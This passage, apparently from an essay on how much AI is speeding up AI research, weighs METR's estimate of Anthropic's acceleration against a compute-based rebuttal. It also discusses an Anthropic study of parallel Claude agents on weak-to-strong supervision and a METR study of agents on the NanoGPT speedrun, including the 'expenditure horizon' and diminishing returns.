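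*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments use compute too. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. After counting those chips, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI.

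His model raises labor to the power 0.55 and R&D compute to the power 0.45. If labor alone changes, it has to grow 3.5-fold to double software progress. If compute grows along with it, each only has to double, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that 55% share to METR's 80% gives 44%. If compute is fixed, an acceleration that needed extra experiment chips would be smaller.

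Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports as one of METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic introduced several better models during the period, and each can find improvements that the previous one missed, so returns could fall steeply for any one model without doing so for the company as a whole.

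### More agents of the same ability

Faster inference makes it possible to run more copies of an existing model, and an Anthropic study shows what a group of identical agents can do. Anthropic gave parallel Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran the tests and shared their findings. The floor for comparing results was the weak model's performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

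Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. If each human worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked about ten times as many hours in total. Anthropic did not compare teams of different sizes, so it is unclear how much the last few agents added. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as Epoch AI's argument about scale would predict.

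A METR study published in July 2026 comes closer to testing the effect of adding more of the same labor, because it tracked what agents achieved as their budget grew. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated the returns to human work from interviews with two leading contestants and an AI judge's reading of the code. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor. The cost stayed roughly the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so ideas did not get noticeably harder to find over that range. METR doubts this would hold for longer. One contestant said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

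METR then gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The same money would have bought about a 4% improvement from people. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the agents' speedup was worth keeping, and described most of their changes as adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which recombined the same few settings.

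METR summarizes each model by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more for the same money. For Opus 4.8 the horizon was $3,300, an amount with which people would achieve a 1.3% improvement. If the run used its whole $10,000 budget, the remaining $6,700 added only about 0.2 percentage points, while people would have added 2.7. The horizon is uncertain because it depends on how much human progress is assumed to cost. It falls to $120 if 1% of progress costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

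METR explains the falling returns by comparing the search for improvements to picking apples. Each model can reach only certain improvements, and it finds those quickly and cheaply. A second copy can reach only the same improvements, which the first has already found, so running an agent twice does not double the gain. People can reach harder improvements, so their returns fall more slowly.

Cheaper inference would have helped METR's agents very little. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and inference the rest. A 20% cut in inference cost, like the one OpenAI reported, would have lowered the total by 2–6%. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully because they always had 32 GPUs available. If experiments took only half the budget, the same cut would save 10%. Research on inference itself may also need fewer chips per test, though the kernel searches had their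 own queue for measurements.

As with kernels, extra agents would help more on problems that no agent has worked on yet. Once the easy improvements run out, progress depends on a better model. In METR's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. If the apple-picking account is right, extra copies of them would have found none either. The gains of 1–1.5% came from newer models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones since.
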